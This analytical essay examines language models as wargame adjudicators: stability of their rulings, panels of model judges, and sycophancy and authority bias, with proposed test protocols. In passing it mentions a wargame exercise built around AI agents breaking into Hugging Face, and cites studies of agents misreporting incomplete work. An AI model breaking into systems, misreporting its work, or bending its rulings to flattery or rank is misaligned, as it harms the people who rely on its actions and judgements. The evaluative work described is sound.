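In this first trial the instructors deliberately gave the model no criteria for deciding outcomes. It used three of its own, judging how a plan balanced risk against decisiveness, how well it combined different kinds of forces, and how it dealt with allies. Spahr and colleagues observe that these generally match the curriculum. That is a concern for umpiring, because an instructor would reward these qualities in a staff paper, but a well-integrated plan can still fail for lack of missiles. The college proposes to fix this with a spreadsheet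 listing what the model should look for. The staff also want agreed figures for recurring questions, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours, and these should be kept in a ledger.

The groups began with a government-provided version of Ask Sage, but it kept freezing and losing information, so they all moved to commercial products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They often relied on instructors' personal subscriptions. The scenarios were fictional and the information unclassified, but the plans could still reveal how American officers think. Spahr and colleagues conclude that the military needs a capable model on a closed network.

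They call the results "universally positive", but they were judging their own trial, which they ran in a few seminars. They did not measure whether students learned more from this game than from the older, stricter one.

### Joining a language model to a simulation

A simulation can decide more of a wargame's outcomes than dice can. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US government, has built a tool called GenWar Sim that connects a language model to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a program the American military uses to simulate weapons and battles. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) reports that a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up a scenario in AFSIM. Kelly Diaz, who manages the GenWar Sim project, took a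 week of AFSIM training and still couldn't do anything with the program.

In GenWar Sim, a player types a plan in ordinary English, the language model translates it into inputs for AFSIM, and AFSIM calculates the outcome. According to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, the player gets the result in about a minute. An earlier trial, described in Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, had two Blue players and one Red, any of whom could be a person or a model. The team got a new scenario running in less than two weeks.

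The two programs answer different questions, and in a game like the Maravel quarantine some questions are beyond both:

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Which ships, routes and times do Blue's orders mean? | The language model |
| Can the cutters reach the convoy before it docks, and whose radar sees whom? | AFSIM |
| Will a Red captain block a tanker with a destroyer beside it? | A Red player, or an assumption that somebody entered beforehand |
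| Will state insurance bring the shipowners back? | An umpire's judgement |

APL's staff say that AFSIM limits the effect of the language model's inventions by rejecting inputs that make no sense. Andrew Mara, who headed national security analysis there, told Breaking Defense that the model couldn't land 16 aircraft on the moon. But AFSIM can't detect when a sensible order differs from the one the player gave. If Blue's players want the destroyers to stay "close" to the tankers and the language model enters five miles, AFSIM will simulate five miles, even if the players meant another distance. Players should therefore see the translated orders before the simulation runs. APL's announcements don't include an error rate for the translation.

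Diaz told AFCEA that the tool is much less detailed than simulation studies that take three to twelve months, and that it won't replace them. It helps least with the last two questions in the table, which policy games are mostly about. APL built a separate tool for those questions, SAGE, in which language models can play officials, foreign leaders or the umpire. SAGE has no physics engine to reject a bad answer. James Miller, a former under secretary of defense who works at APL, admitted that games with no human players tended to "go off the rails", though he thought even strange outcomes could give people something to think about.

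### The objection that technology spoils the game

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, of the Naval War College's wargaming department, argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (2025) that people pushing for more technology often misunderstand what wargames are for. They mainly discuss simulations but extend the argument to AI. Players can ask a human expert why an aircraft carrier survived a missile attack and dispute the answer, but they often accept the same ruling from a computer without question, a habit known as automation bias. Detailed charts and percentages make the ruling look more certain than any data on future wars can justify.

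They also worry that a commander trying to "beat the machine" will study the program's habits instead of the enemy's. He may then change a real war plan based on what defeated a simulated opponent.

The comparison makes human umpires look better than they are, since, as Weuve and colleagues warned, they are sometimes too rushed to explain a ruling. A language model can produce an explanation in plain English for players to challenge. But a fluent explanation, like a chart, may discourage questions, and it may also be falsely precise. In the Pacific Strategy game, the model reported that China had lost about 70 per cent of two brigades in a failed landing. The instructors had decided the battle, and the model produced that figure after consulting the scenario's list of forces. The article describes no combat calculation behind it. The warning about beating the machine also applies, since students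 who discover that the model rewards attention to allies will soon add more allies to their plans.

Supporters mostly reply that the technology frees people for better work. Spahr and colleagues say that a model which drafts the reports lets instructors concentrate on teaching. Weller and colleagues add that experienced game staff are scarce, and that players who are embarrassed to ask a person the same question twice will ask a chatbot. These are good reasons, provided the staff spend the saved time with the players. The Army War College didn't measure the time saved, and its detailed reports still took up to an hour. In the German prototype, waiting for the model to write often slowed the game, although faster models have appeared since.

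Compton and colleagues accept several uses of AI and simulation. Simulations of likely engagements, run before a game, can give umpires a range of results to look up. During the game, software can work out which sensors detect which units, and afterwards AI can help analysts sort through the notes. Interest has also grown at their college, the U.S. Naval War College (2026), which hosted a conference on AI in analytical wargaming that September.

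The sharpest disagreement is about whether to use a simulation when players argue. Diaz suggests that veterans who disagree about a battlefield problem can run it through GenWar Sim and have a better-informed discussion. Compton and colleagues think the value of a wargame lies in the players' discussions, and would not want a computer to cut one short. Veterans arguing about the range of a missile should run the simulation and move on, but they should keep arguing about whether Red's leaders would back down, because there the simulation can only return an assumption that somebody typed in.

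## Testing how stable the model's rulings are

The log of the Maravel game shows that Blue's second convoy failed because of the model's two-point adjustment. It doesn't show whether the model would make the same adjustment if the staff sent it the same text again. If it often wouldn't, the finding that convoys fail depends a good deal on chance that the record of die rolls doesn't include.

In October 2026, Epstein ran the most direct test so far of how stable the model's rulings are. Different adjudicators made new rulings on moves from finished games, using the original die rolls.

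### The same moves on the same dice

The games came from an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, act over six one-month turns. Epstein used nine games, one for each combination of three standards of evidence and three sequences of die rolls. Each game had 42 moves, for a total of 378. A script supplied every move, so no player reacted to a ruling.

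Epstein used four methods to adjudicate these moves: the exercise's own rulebook, a model ruling semi-rigidly, a model ruling freely, and a panel of four models from different developers. Epstein tried both single-model methods with Anthropic's Opus 5 and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel's models gave odds without access to one another's answers, and the median of those odds determined the ruling.

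Suppose a player gives a move a 60 per cent chance. As in the Maravel game, the rulebook's target is 9, from round((100 − 60) / 5) + 1, but this time the arguments add 2 to the roll. The die shows 10, which becomes 12 and beats the target, so the move succeeds. Gemini, ruling freely on the same move, sets a target of 12 and adds nothing, so the same roll fails and counts as one changed outcome.

Whether a disagreement between rulings is counted depends on the die roll. Under the rulebook, this move succeeds on a 7 or more, a 70 per cent chance. Under Gemini's ruling, it succeeds on a 12 or more, a 45 per cent chance. The results therefore differ only on rolls of 7 to 11. Had the die shown 15, for example, the move would have succeeded under both rulings.

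Epstein tested single rulings rather than replaying whole games. In a replay, one different ruling on turn two would lead real players to different moves on turn three, and nobody could then tell which later differences came from the adjudicator. The results therefore don't show how much an early change in a ruling would alter the rest of a live game.

### Asking the same model twice

About six weeks after the first runs, Epstein had Opus and Gemini rule on the moves again. The noise floor is the share of outcomes that changed. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals.

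| Model | Adjusting the rulebook (semi-rigid) | Ruling alone (free) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% (1.3 to 4.9) | 15.9% (12.6 to 18.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% (3.7 to 8.5) | 13.5% (10.8 to 16.4) |

In a 42-move game, a second run of Opus would change about one outcome under the semi-rigid method and about seven under the free one. A second run of Gemini would change two or three under the semi-rigid method and about six under the free one.

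As Epstein says, a model that starts from a rulebook should be expected to vary less than one that starts from nothing, and the experiment measures how much less. The models had the same information under both methods, so missing facts don't explain the gap. Opus was more stable than Gemini even though Gemini left the rulebook's target unchanged far more often, so the steadier model wasn't simply copying the rulebook.

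Studies of models that grade other models' work suggest that how much verdicts vary between runs depends heavily on the question. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a judge model decided whether an agent had admitted, omitted or misreported that its work was incomplete. A single verdict matched the majority of eight runs 97.7 per cent of the time. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better, and on average 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. About half of the questions produced almost no disagreement, while the rest averaged nearly 24 per cent. Rulings on wargame moves probably divide in the same way, with runs agreeing on whether a convoy can cover the distance but differing on whether Red's captains will give way.

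Turning down a model's randomness reduces disagreement but does not eliminate it. Yagubyan set the "temperature", which controls how far a model strays from its most likely next word, to zero. Disagreement fell from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for one model and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for the other. Epstein left every model at its provider's default temperature, so a lower setting might reduce the disagreement found there.

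Some of the change over six weeks may come from updates to the models, because Epstein did not use fixed versions. The software also started each Opus repeat twice by mistake. Epstein used all three runs, but the duplicates were given some of each other's earlier rulings, so they were not fully independent. Neither problem looks large enough to account for the gap of 7 to 13 points between the methods.

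### Swapping one model for another

Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7 per cent of outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 17.5 per cent under the free one. Most of that is noise, because two identical models would still disagree as often as either disagrees with itself. Epstein therefore subtracts the average of the two models' noise floors, which leaves an excess of 3.3 percentage points under the semi-rigid method and 2.8 under the free one. Both intervals include zero when calculated in the stricter of two ways, so nine games are too few to show that the models differ.

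An excess of 3 points can also reflect larger differences between the models than it suggests. Suppose that on a given move and roll, Opus rules "success" with probability p and Gemini with probability q. One ruling from each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the average of their noise floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (p − q)². The excess is therefore an average of squared differences, and squaring makes moderate differences look small. An excess of 3 points would arise if the models' chances of ruling "success" differed by about 17 percentage points on every move, or if they always gave opposite rulings on 3% of moves and agreed on the rest.

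A control team would want to know which it was, because if the rulings flatly contradict each other on three moves, a person can review those moves. Two or three runs per model are too few to tell.

### Why the pass rate hides the changes

The obvious check on a new umpire, comparing how often it lets moves succeed with how often the old one did, would have found very little in Epstein's data. The Opus rows here come from runs inside an agent session, the set-up Epstein also used for the repeats.

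| Adjudicator | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Net change in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | 271 | | |
| Opus 5, adjusting the rulebook | 258 | 19 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook | 279 | 18 | +8 |
| Opus 5, alone | 280 | 47 | +9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone | 251 | 44 | −20 |
| Panel of four | 279 | 40 | +8 |

The panel turned 24 of the rulebook's failures into successes and 16 of its successes into failures, so the panel's 40 changes raised the number of successes by only 8. When Gemini adjusted the rulebook, it reached the same number of successes with fewer than half as many changes.

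The total number of successes hardly matters in a policy game. If one umpire lets the convoy through and stops the peace talks, and another does the reverse, both have allowed one success, but the sponsor reads opposite accounts of what happened. Some of these changes in rulings are also noise. When a model ruled alone, its own inconsistency would account for a little over half of its differences from the rulebook, leaving 4 to 5 points.

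### Why the panel's spread gave no warning

The spread in the panel's odds was barely correlated (0.02) with whether a ruling's outcome changed. Outcomes changed in 9.1 per cent of the rulings where the members' odds were close together and in 10.5 per cent of those where they were far apart. Epstein had predicted that a wide spread would mark a doubtful ruling, as it is supposed to among human umpires.

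Epstein concludes that the spread "does not know when the panel is unstable", but the test did not measure that. It counted an outcome as "changed" when the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's. Epstein never ran the panel a second time, so it is unknown whether a wide spread predicts that the panel would contradict itself. The single die roll makes the result even less clear, because a very high or very low roll hides a sharp disagreement over a move.

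Disagreement between models has been informative elsewhere. Meta's *Jagged Judges* (2026) had nine models judge hard cases, such as whether a text was toxic or written by a machine. Of the predictors that needed little compute, the size of the majority best predicted which verdicts would change when challenged, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude. The questions had a few set answers, though, and the study measured a different kind of instability. I would still record the spread between models' rulings in a wargame, but I wouldn't skip a review because the spread was narrow.

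The models' stated confidence was no more useful. The lowest figure any panel member gave was 0.56, and the average was 0.76. Asking for a number may be part of the problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been unsure. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of cases when it answered in words, and in 80 per cent when it had to pick a number. A control team could instead ask the model to describe what would make its ruling wrong, though no one seems to have tested whether this works when a model is the umpire.

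### Counting the rulings behind a finding

Epstein checked how often each of the original exercise's four published findings appeared when a different adjudicator ruled. The last column covers all runs in which models ruled, including repeats.

| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Games with the finding, rulebook | Games with the finding, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The characters adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
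| The laboratory opens its records to outside investigators | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| The next generation of agents resumes its predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators name a weakness in their own evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about resumed work changed under four of the six model adjudicators on their first run, and it changed again every time Epstein repeated a run. The finding about release conditions held in all nine games on every first run. Across the repeats, it failed in only one game, when Gemini ruled alone.

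The difference comes from how the exercise produces each finding. Agents resume their predecessors' work if one particular move succeeds, so changing the ruling on that move reverses the finding in that game. The release condition depends on a running total that about 21 rulings per game raise or lower, so changing one ruling seldom moves the total across the threshold.

Epstein hypothesizes from four findings that the number of rulings behind a finding affects how much it moves, but the number isn't the whole explanation. The finding that rests on 11 rulings moved less than the one that rests on 15. The margin also matters, since a single move is safe if it succeeds on almost any roll, and a total built from 190 rulings is fragile if it ends just above the threshold. An analyst should therefore report how close each result was along with the number of rulings.

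In Epstein's repeat runs, the semi-rigid method made individual rulings much steadier, but the findings changed about as often as under the free method, a result Epstein doesn't dwell on. Each run produced 36 results, from four findings in each of nine games. Across the two models, a second run changed 5 of 72 results under the semi-rigid method and 6 of 72 under the free one. These numbers are too small to rule out that the semi-rigid method makes findings steadier too, but each finding still needs to be checked even when rulings vary little between runs.

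### What a panel of models adds

A panel of models is only a weak remedy for one model's quirks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers answer questions that 100 people had already labelled, and the models tended to make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The nine models had a measured correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Four models with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 1.8.

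Choosing models from different developers did little to help, and the three most similar pairs in the study each combined models from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) found the same problem in models that forecast the results of product experiments. Their consensus was reproducible, but it was not evidence that they were right.

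Asking one model several times and taking the majority answer adds even less accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that five votes raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Repetition removes random variation, but most of this model's errors were not random.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three models reduced average bias by 35 to 37 per cent when judging sentiment and toxicity, with smaller gains from each further member. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) could not show that the median of several models beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of questions. These results are compatible, because a panel can improve on a typical judge without improving on the best one. In most wargames the control team has no answer key, so it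 can't find out which model is best. A small panel is a reasonable protection against picking a bad one.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) prove in *RoPoLL* that one badly failing judge can pull the average of a panel's answers arbitrarily far from the truth. A judge can fail, for example, because the software reads a garbled reply as a row of zeros. Taking the median instead protects against such failures as long as most of the judges work.

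Epstein's panel also used the median, but its first version took separate medians of the targets and the bonuses. On one move the four models set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6. These rulings give fairly similar odds of 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, even though the targets differ widely. Separate medians would have paired a target of 13 with a bonus of 4.5, a combination that no model proposed. The corrected version converts each ruling into odds and then takes the median.

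### Stable rulings can still be wrong

Epstein's experiment does not show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same moves. Rulings can be consistent and still wrong, as they were in the program that always left Blue's aircraft nearly useless at night. Models can have the same fault. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges and found two that gave almost identical verdicts on every run while clearly favouring answers because of the order in which they were presented.

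The missing human baseline also limits criticism of the models for their noise floor of 16 per cent. Two experienced officers' rulings on the same case might differ more often than that, and so might one officer's rulings on different days.

The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one exercise about an AI incident, whose nine games share much of their text, and only two models had repeat runs. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that built the exercise, and acknowledges that the consultancy could profit from wider use of these methods. Anthropic's Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text, and one of the judges tested was a Claude model. The records are available only on request, and the exercise software isn't public. To its credit, the paper reports its failed prediction and the duplicated runs. The gap between the two methods is large and appears in both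 models, so I expect a replication to find it too, but the exact percentages may not carry over to a game about a blockade.

### A test protocol for the control team

A control team can apply most of this to its own game, starting with the rulings from a rehearsal. First, the staff send every ruling to the same model again, using the exact text they saved. They should compare the odds as well as the outcomes. If the model gives Blue a 55 per cent chance on one run and 65 on the next, two of the die's twenty faces will produce a different result. The average gap across all moves estimates the share of outcomes that would change, without depending on one set of dice rolls. One of the repeats should reword the instructions without changing their meaning, because doing so altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases in Yagubyan's tests.

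For a close and important move, the staff can also run the model several times before rolling and use the median odds. Yagubyan needed 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to reliably match that of 50 runs, and even 50 were not enough on the hardest questions. If the odds still vary widely after a dozen runs, a person should make the ruling.

Next, a model from another developer rules on the same moves, also twice. The staff subtract the average of the two noise floors from the disagreement between the models, then read the moves on which the models consistently disagree. The rulings on these moves often depend on an unwritten assumption, such as whether Red's captains may act without orders.

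The blind human audit is the most expensive step and comes closest to testing whether the rulings are sound. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the moves without seeing the models' answers. The two should work from the same information as the model, write down odds, and not confer. Their answers should not be merged into one "human" verdict. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied models that grade descriptions of computer code, found that pooled human labels often made models appear to match or surpass people when the people themselves disagreed. The audit should instead check whether the model differs from each wargamer by more than the wargamers differ from each other.

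An audit of 40 rulings will reveal only large problems. If the model and an umpire disagree on 8 of them, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 10 to 35 per cent. Half of the sample should therefore be chosen at random, to estimate the overall rate, and the other half should come from the rulings that the main conclusions depend on. Even then, the audit measures only how often the model agrees with experts, who may share a mistaken belief about how Red behaves.

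After the game, the analyst lists the rulings behind each conclusion and checks whether the conclusion holds up in the repeat runs. A conclusion that does not appear in a second run can go into the report as a possibility worth discussing, but not as a finding.

Finally, the team publishes the results. Epstein proposes an "adjudication statement" of eight items to accompany any result that an AI judge helped to produce. For the Maravel game it might look like this, with invented figures:

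| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Semi-rigid. The model may move the modifier by two points with written reasons, and the lead umpire approves the odds before the roll |
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings and surrounding software, and what happens when a reply fails |
| Instructions | Full text in an annex, with the order of the moves |
| Agreement between models | A second developer's model changed 4 of 42 outcomes |
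| The model's share of the result | At most two points either way on a twenty-sided die |
| Human audit | Two umpires, 20 rulings. The model disagreed with them on 4 and 5, and they disagreed with each other on 3 |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | "Escorted convoys fail" rests on 2 rulings, one of which the model's adjustment decided |
| Noise floor | A second run changed 2 of 42 outcomes |

Most of these entries come from records a careful team already keeps. In Epstein's own statement, the human audit entry reads "None. Planned".

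## Sycophancy and other biases in the model's rulings

Sending a model the same text twice can't show whether it favours confident players, because both copies contain the confident wording. If the model gives better odds to whoever writes the most impressive plan, the sponsor learns which team argued best instead of what the game was meant to test.

### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models are trained to win human approval. After a model has learned to follow instructions, its developers often show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so the training rewards agreement as well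 as accuracy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues documented this preference in both people and reward models.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On opinion questions with two possible answers, the models sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time before any instruction training, and 80 to 92 per cent of the time after training on example requests and replies. Across three tests, the models were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic at that stage as they were after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Large commercial models may differ, but a control team shouldn't assume that a developer can remove sycophancy just by collecting better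 human feedback.

In the Maravel game, pressure on the model to agree could come from several sources. Blue's players may write that their convoy has a 90 per cent chance when they think it has 60. A staff officer may submit four polished pages for Blue when Red has submitted three lines. After the ruling, a retired admiral on the Blue team may protest that no cutter captain would block a destroyer. The organisers may also have mentioned in the prompt that the sponsor hopes to demonstrate the value of escorts. This mention of the sponsor's hopes worries me most, because it bears on every ruling and the players never see it.

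### Stated odds and the target on the die

The closest evidence from a wargame is a set of correlations, in Epstein's replay of 378 moves, between the chance of success a player claimed and the target the adjudicator set for the die roll. A correlation of −1 means the target fell exactly in step as the claimed chance rose, and 0 means the claims didn't predict the target.

| Adjudicator | Correlation |
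|---|---|
| Rulebook | −1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook | −0.93 |
| Opus 5, adjusting the rulebook (two set-ups) | −0.65 and −0.60 |
| Opus 5, alone (two set-ups) | −0.41 and −0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone | −0.31 |
| Panel of four models | +0.09 |

The strong correlations near the top do not prove flattery. The rulebook calculates its target from the player's claim, so its correlation of −1.00 is arithmetic. A model that adjusts the rulebook starts from that target, so raising a claim from 60 to 80 per cent gains the player 20 percentage points before the model makes any adjustment. Gemini left the target unchanged in 93 per cent of rulings, so its −0.93 mostly reflects the formula. Opus left it unchanged in only 16 per cent.

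The correlations for models ruling alone are weaker, and they are also ambiguous because some moves really are easier than others. If players estimate their chances reasonably well, an umpire who never saw their claims would still set lower targets for the moves they were confident about. The panel's +0.09 isn't clearly a strength either, because it may mean that the panel ignored useful information in the players' claims.

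The correlations also leave out the bonuses that a single model adds to the roll. When Opus ruled alone, its average target was 11.7 in one set-up and 7.4 in the other, but the average chance of success was nearly the same, at 75 and 77 per cent. The panel's target already includes any bonus, so its correlation isn't strictly comparable with the others. Epstein treats these correlations as a supporting check.

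On average, the players claimed a 58.5 per cent chance of success, and every adjudicator gave a higher figure, from 67 to 77 per cent. The rulebook averaged 74 per cent with no model involved, so the higher figures do not by themselves show sycophancy. Testing whether a model's estimate follows the player's would require changing only the player's number and running the model again.

### When a player pushes back

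Most studies of pushback use questions with known answers. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and then presented a conflicting answer with its reasoning. The models adopted the conflicting answer 56 per cent of the time on average when it came as a user's reply, and 44 per cent of the time when they compared the two answers side by side. The most persuasive challenge contained no reasons and simply stated what the answer "should be". It worked 84.5 per cent of the time and made the models give up correct answers in 76 per cent of cases.

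Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones differ widely. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models, most of them on 240 short moral dilemmas. They replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback and counted only the additional verdict changes when the pushback was included. A fairly confident contrary opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict in an extra 38 per cent of replays and Sonnet 5's in an extra 25.5 per cent. Opus 5, one of Epstein's two judges, showed no increase.

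A model's resistance to one kind of pushback barely predicted its resistance to another. GPT-5 mini moved by only 5 points when the user disputed its answer without offering a different one. Haiku 4.5 moved by 22 points under the same challenge and by 13 when the user stated a contrary opinion. A control team that tests a model only by asking "are you sure?" could therefore miss how it responds when the admiral says "I think the convoy gets through".

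Models were most vulnerable to pushback on close calls. The effect was nearly 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's repeated answers were split than on those where they all agreed. On the ten dilemmas where Sonnet 5's answers were most split, it reached 92 points. An umpire model gets mostly close calls, because the ledger and the distance table settle the obvious questions. Average scores on sycophancy tests therefore probably understate the problem for wargames.

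A player who protests may be right. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small open models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones when told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With room for a long reply, one of them, Qwen3-4B, corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 14 per cent of its right ones. If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a share c of its errors and abandons a share k of its correct answers, its accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak. Pushback therefore helps only when a is below c / (c + k), which is 76 per cent for Qwen3-4B with long replies. The model started at 66 per cent and gained almost 6 points. When Lee cut its replies short, it corrected only 12 per cent of its errors and its accuracy did not improve.

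A control team can't apply this rule directly because it doesn't know how often its umpire is right. The formula does show that protests can reduce accuracy more when the umpire is more accurate to begin with.

Nobody has published a test of live players arguing with a model umpire. Epstein's exercise software can show a player the model's reasoning and accept one rebuttal before the roll, but replaying scripted moves can't test that feature. The studies above use a single scripted challenge, while a real player knows the scenario, may keep arguing for several turns and will sometimes have a good point.

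### Rank, sources and the sponsor's hopes

Researchers disagree about whether a player's seniority would matter. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion swayed models regardless of the expertise the user claimed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that such tests describe skill, not institutional position, and that models may discount what users say about themselves. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally yielded more as the user's stated expertise rose, though the pattern varied between models. A move sheet headed "submitted by Admiral Hale" is closer to institutional authority, so I wouldn't rely on the 2025 result to conclude that rank has no effect.

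Claims attributed to a source may sway a model more than a user's insistence does. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar, 2026), a note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer overturned 45 to 88 per cent of correct answers in seven of eight models. Kumar could suppress this deference inside a model without equally affecting its agreement with users, so training a model to be less sycophantic towards users may leave it just as trusting of sources. In a wargame, the claim "Fleet logistics has confirmed that the cutters are short of fuel" could improve Blue's odds more than repeated insistence would. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) also found that moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased deference in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points.

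No study has measured how a sponsor's hoped-for result affects a model's rulings in a wargame. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It had eight models grade 20 fixed texts. When the prompt included a low "prior score" picked at random, seven of the models gave lower grades, and the share of texts that Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed fell by 22 percentage points. A sponsor's hope differs from a score, but a judge can infer from either what somebody expects. Earlier rulings in the prompt could have a similar effect.

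### Length, order and the model's own text

Early research on model judges described three other biases. Judges favored longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. Zheng and colleagues named all three in 2023, and the first two have changed considerably since.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026. They subtracted the changes in verdict that come from asking the same question twice, much as Epstein does with the noise floor. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, favoured padded answers, while all five newer judges marked them down and fairly often rejected better answers because they were padded. An emotional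 tone or an invented citation still swayed the newer judges about as much as the older ones.

Not every model shows the reversal on length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The length of Blue's four-page plan could therefore help or hurt Blue, depending on which model is the umpire.

Polish can raise a model's score for a text even when the substance stays the same. *Review Arcade* (2026) had models make superficial edits to research papers, and the edits raised a model reviewer's overall score for 36 per cent of the papers. A model can also notice a flaw but barely lower its score. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), model reviewers quoted wrong numbers that the researchers had planted in papers, but five such errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. An umpire model might likewise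 write that two destroyers can't protect three tankers and then barely change the odds, so the staff should check that the odds match the model's reasoning.

The evidence that models prefer their own text is less consistent. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing. More recently, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text tended to favour their own answers, but *Judging the Judges* found that judges didn't consistently favour answers from their own model family.

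If people write every move, a model umpire has no text of its own to favour, unless the players draft their plans with the same model. A preference for its own writing matters more in a program like Snow Globe, where one model can play Red, rule on Red's move and summarise the game. If people play Blue, the umpire may give Red's plan better odds because it resembles the umpire's own writing. If the model plays both sides, the preference may cancel out between the teams, but the summary could still be too uncritical of the model's reasons for its rulings. No one seems to have measured these effects in a wargame.

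### Human umpires under the same pressure

People are not a neutral standard either. Mouat, Dstl and Downes-Martin have all observed that senior officers and sponsors can skew a game run entirely by people. Irrelevant numbers also sway people. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The estimates were 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

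An umpire who depends on the admiral for her next posting has a motive to defer that a model lacks. She may also know, as a model wouldn't, that this admiral always exaggerates. The staff can hide the admiral's identity from a model by deleting the name from the prompt, but they can't hide it from an umpire in the room. No study has compared how far people and models defer on the same wargame moves.

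### A paired-move test

A control team can test its model umpire during rehearsal. It needs about 20 moves to which the model gives middling odds, because those rulings are the easiest to sway. The staff write each move in a plain style and an impressive one. For Blue's convoy, the plain version might read "Two destroyers escort three tankers, which the treasury insures," and the impressive version "A fully integrated escort force of two destroyers will decisively secure the passage of three treasury-insured tankers." Someone outside the team checks that both contain the same facts and the same stated odds. The staff then submit each version under a lieutenant's name and under an admiral's, which makes four versions of each move.

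The model rules on every version five times, each time in a new session, for a total of 400 rulings. The staff then continue each conversation in three separate copies:

- In the first, they neutrally ask the model to state its ruling again.
- In the second, the player protests without giving a reason.
- In the third, the staff insert a mistake into the ruling, such as counting all twelve cutters when two are guarding the seized tanker, and the player points it out.

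The results might look like this, with invented figures for the average chance of success:

| Version | First ruling | After the neutral request | After the empty protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, lieutenant | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Plain, admiral | 51% | 52% | 63% |
| Impressive, lieutenant | 57% | 57% | 66% |
| Impressive, admiral | 60% | 61% | 73% |

Impressive writing adds 8 points here (the average of 7 and 9), and rank alone adds 2. An empty protest adds 10 points compared with the neutral request, which is equivalent to two faces of a twenty-sided die. An admiral's protest gains 3 points more than a lieutenant's.

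The staff should also look at the moves one by one. If style made no difference, the impressive version would get better odds on 15 or more of the 20 moves only about 2 per cent of the time. A 2-point difference, like the one for rank, could easily be chance in a test of this size.

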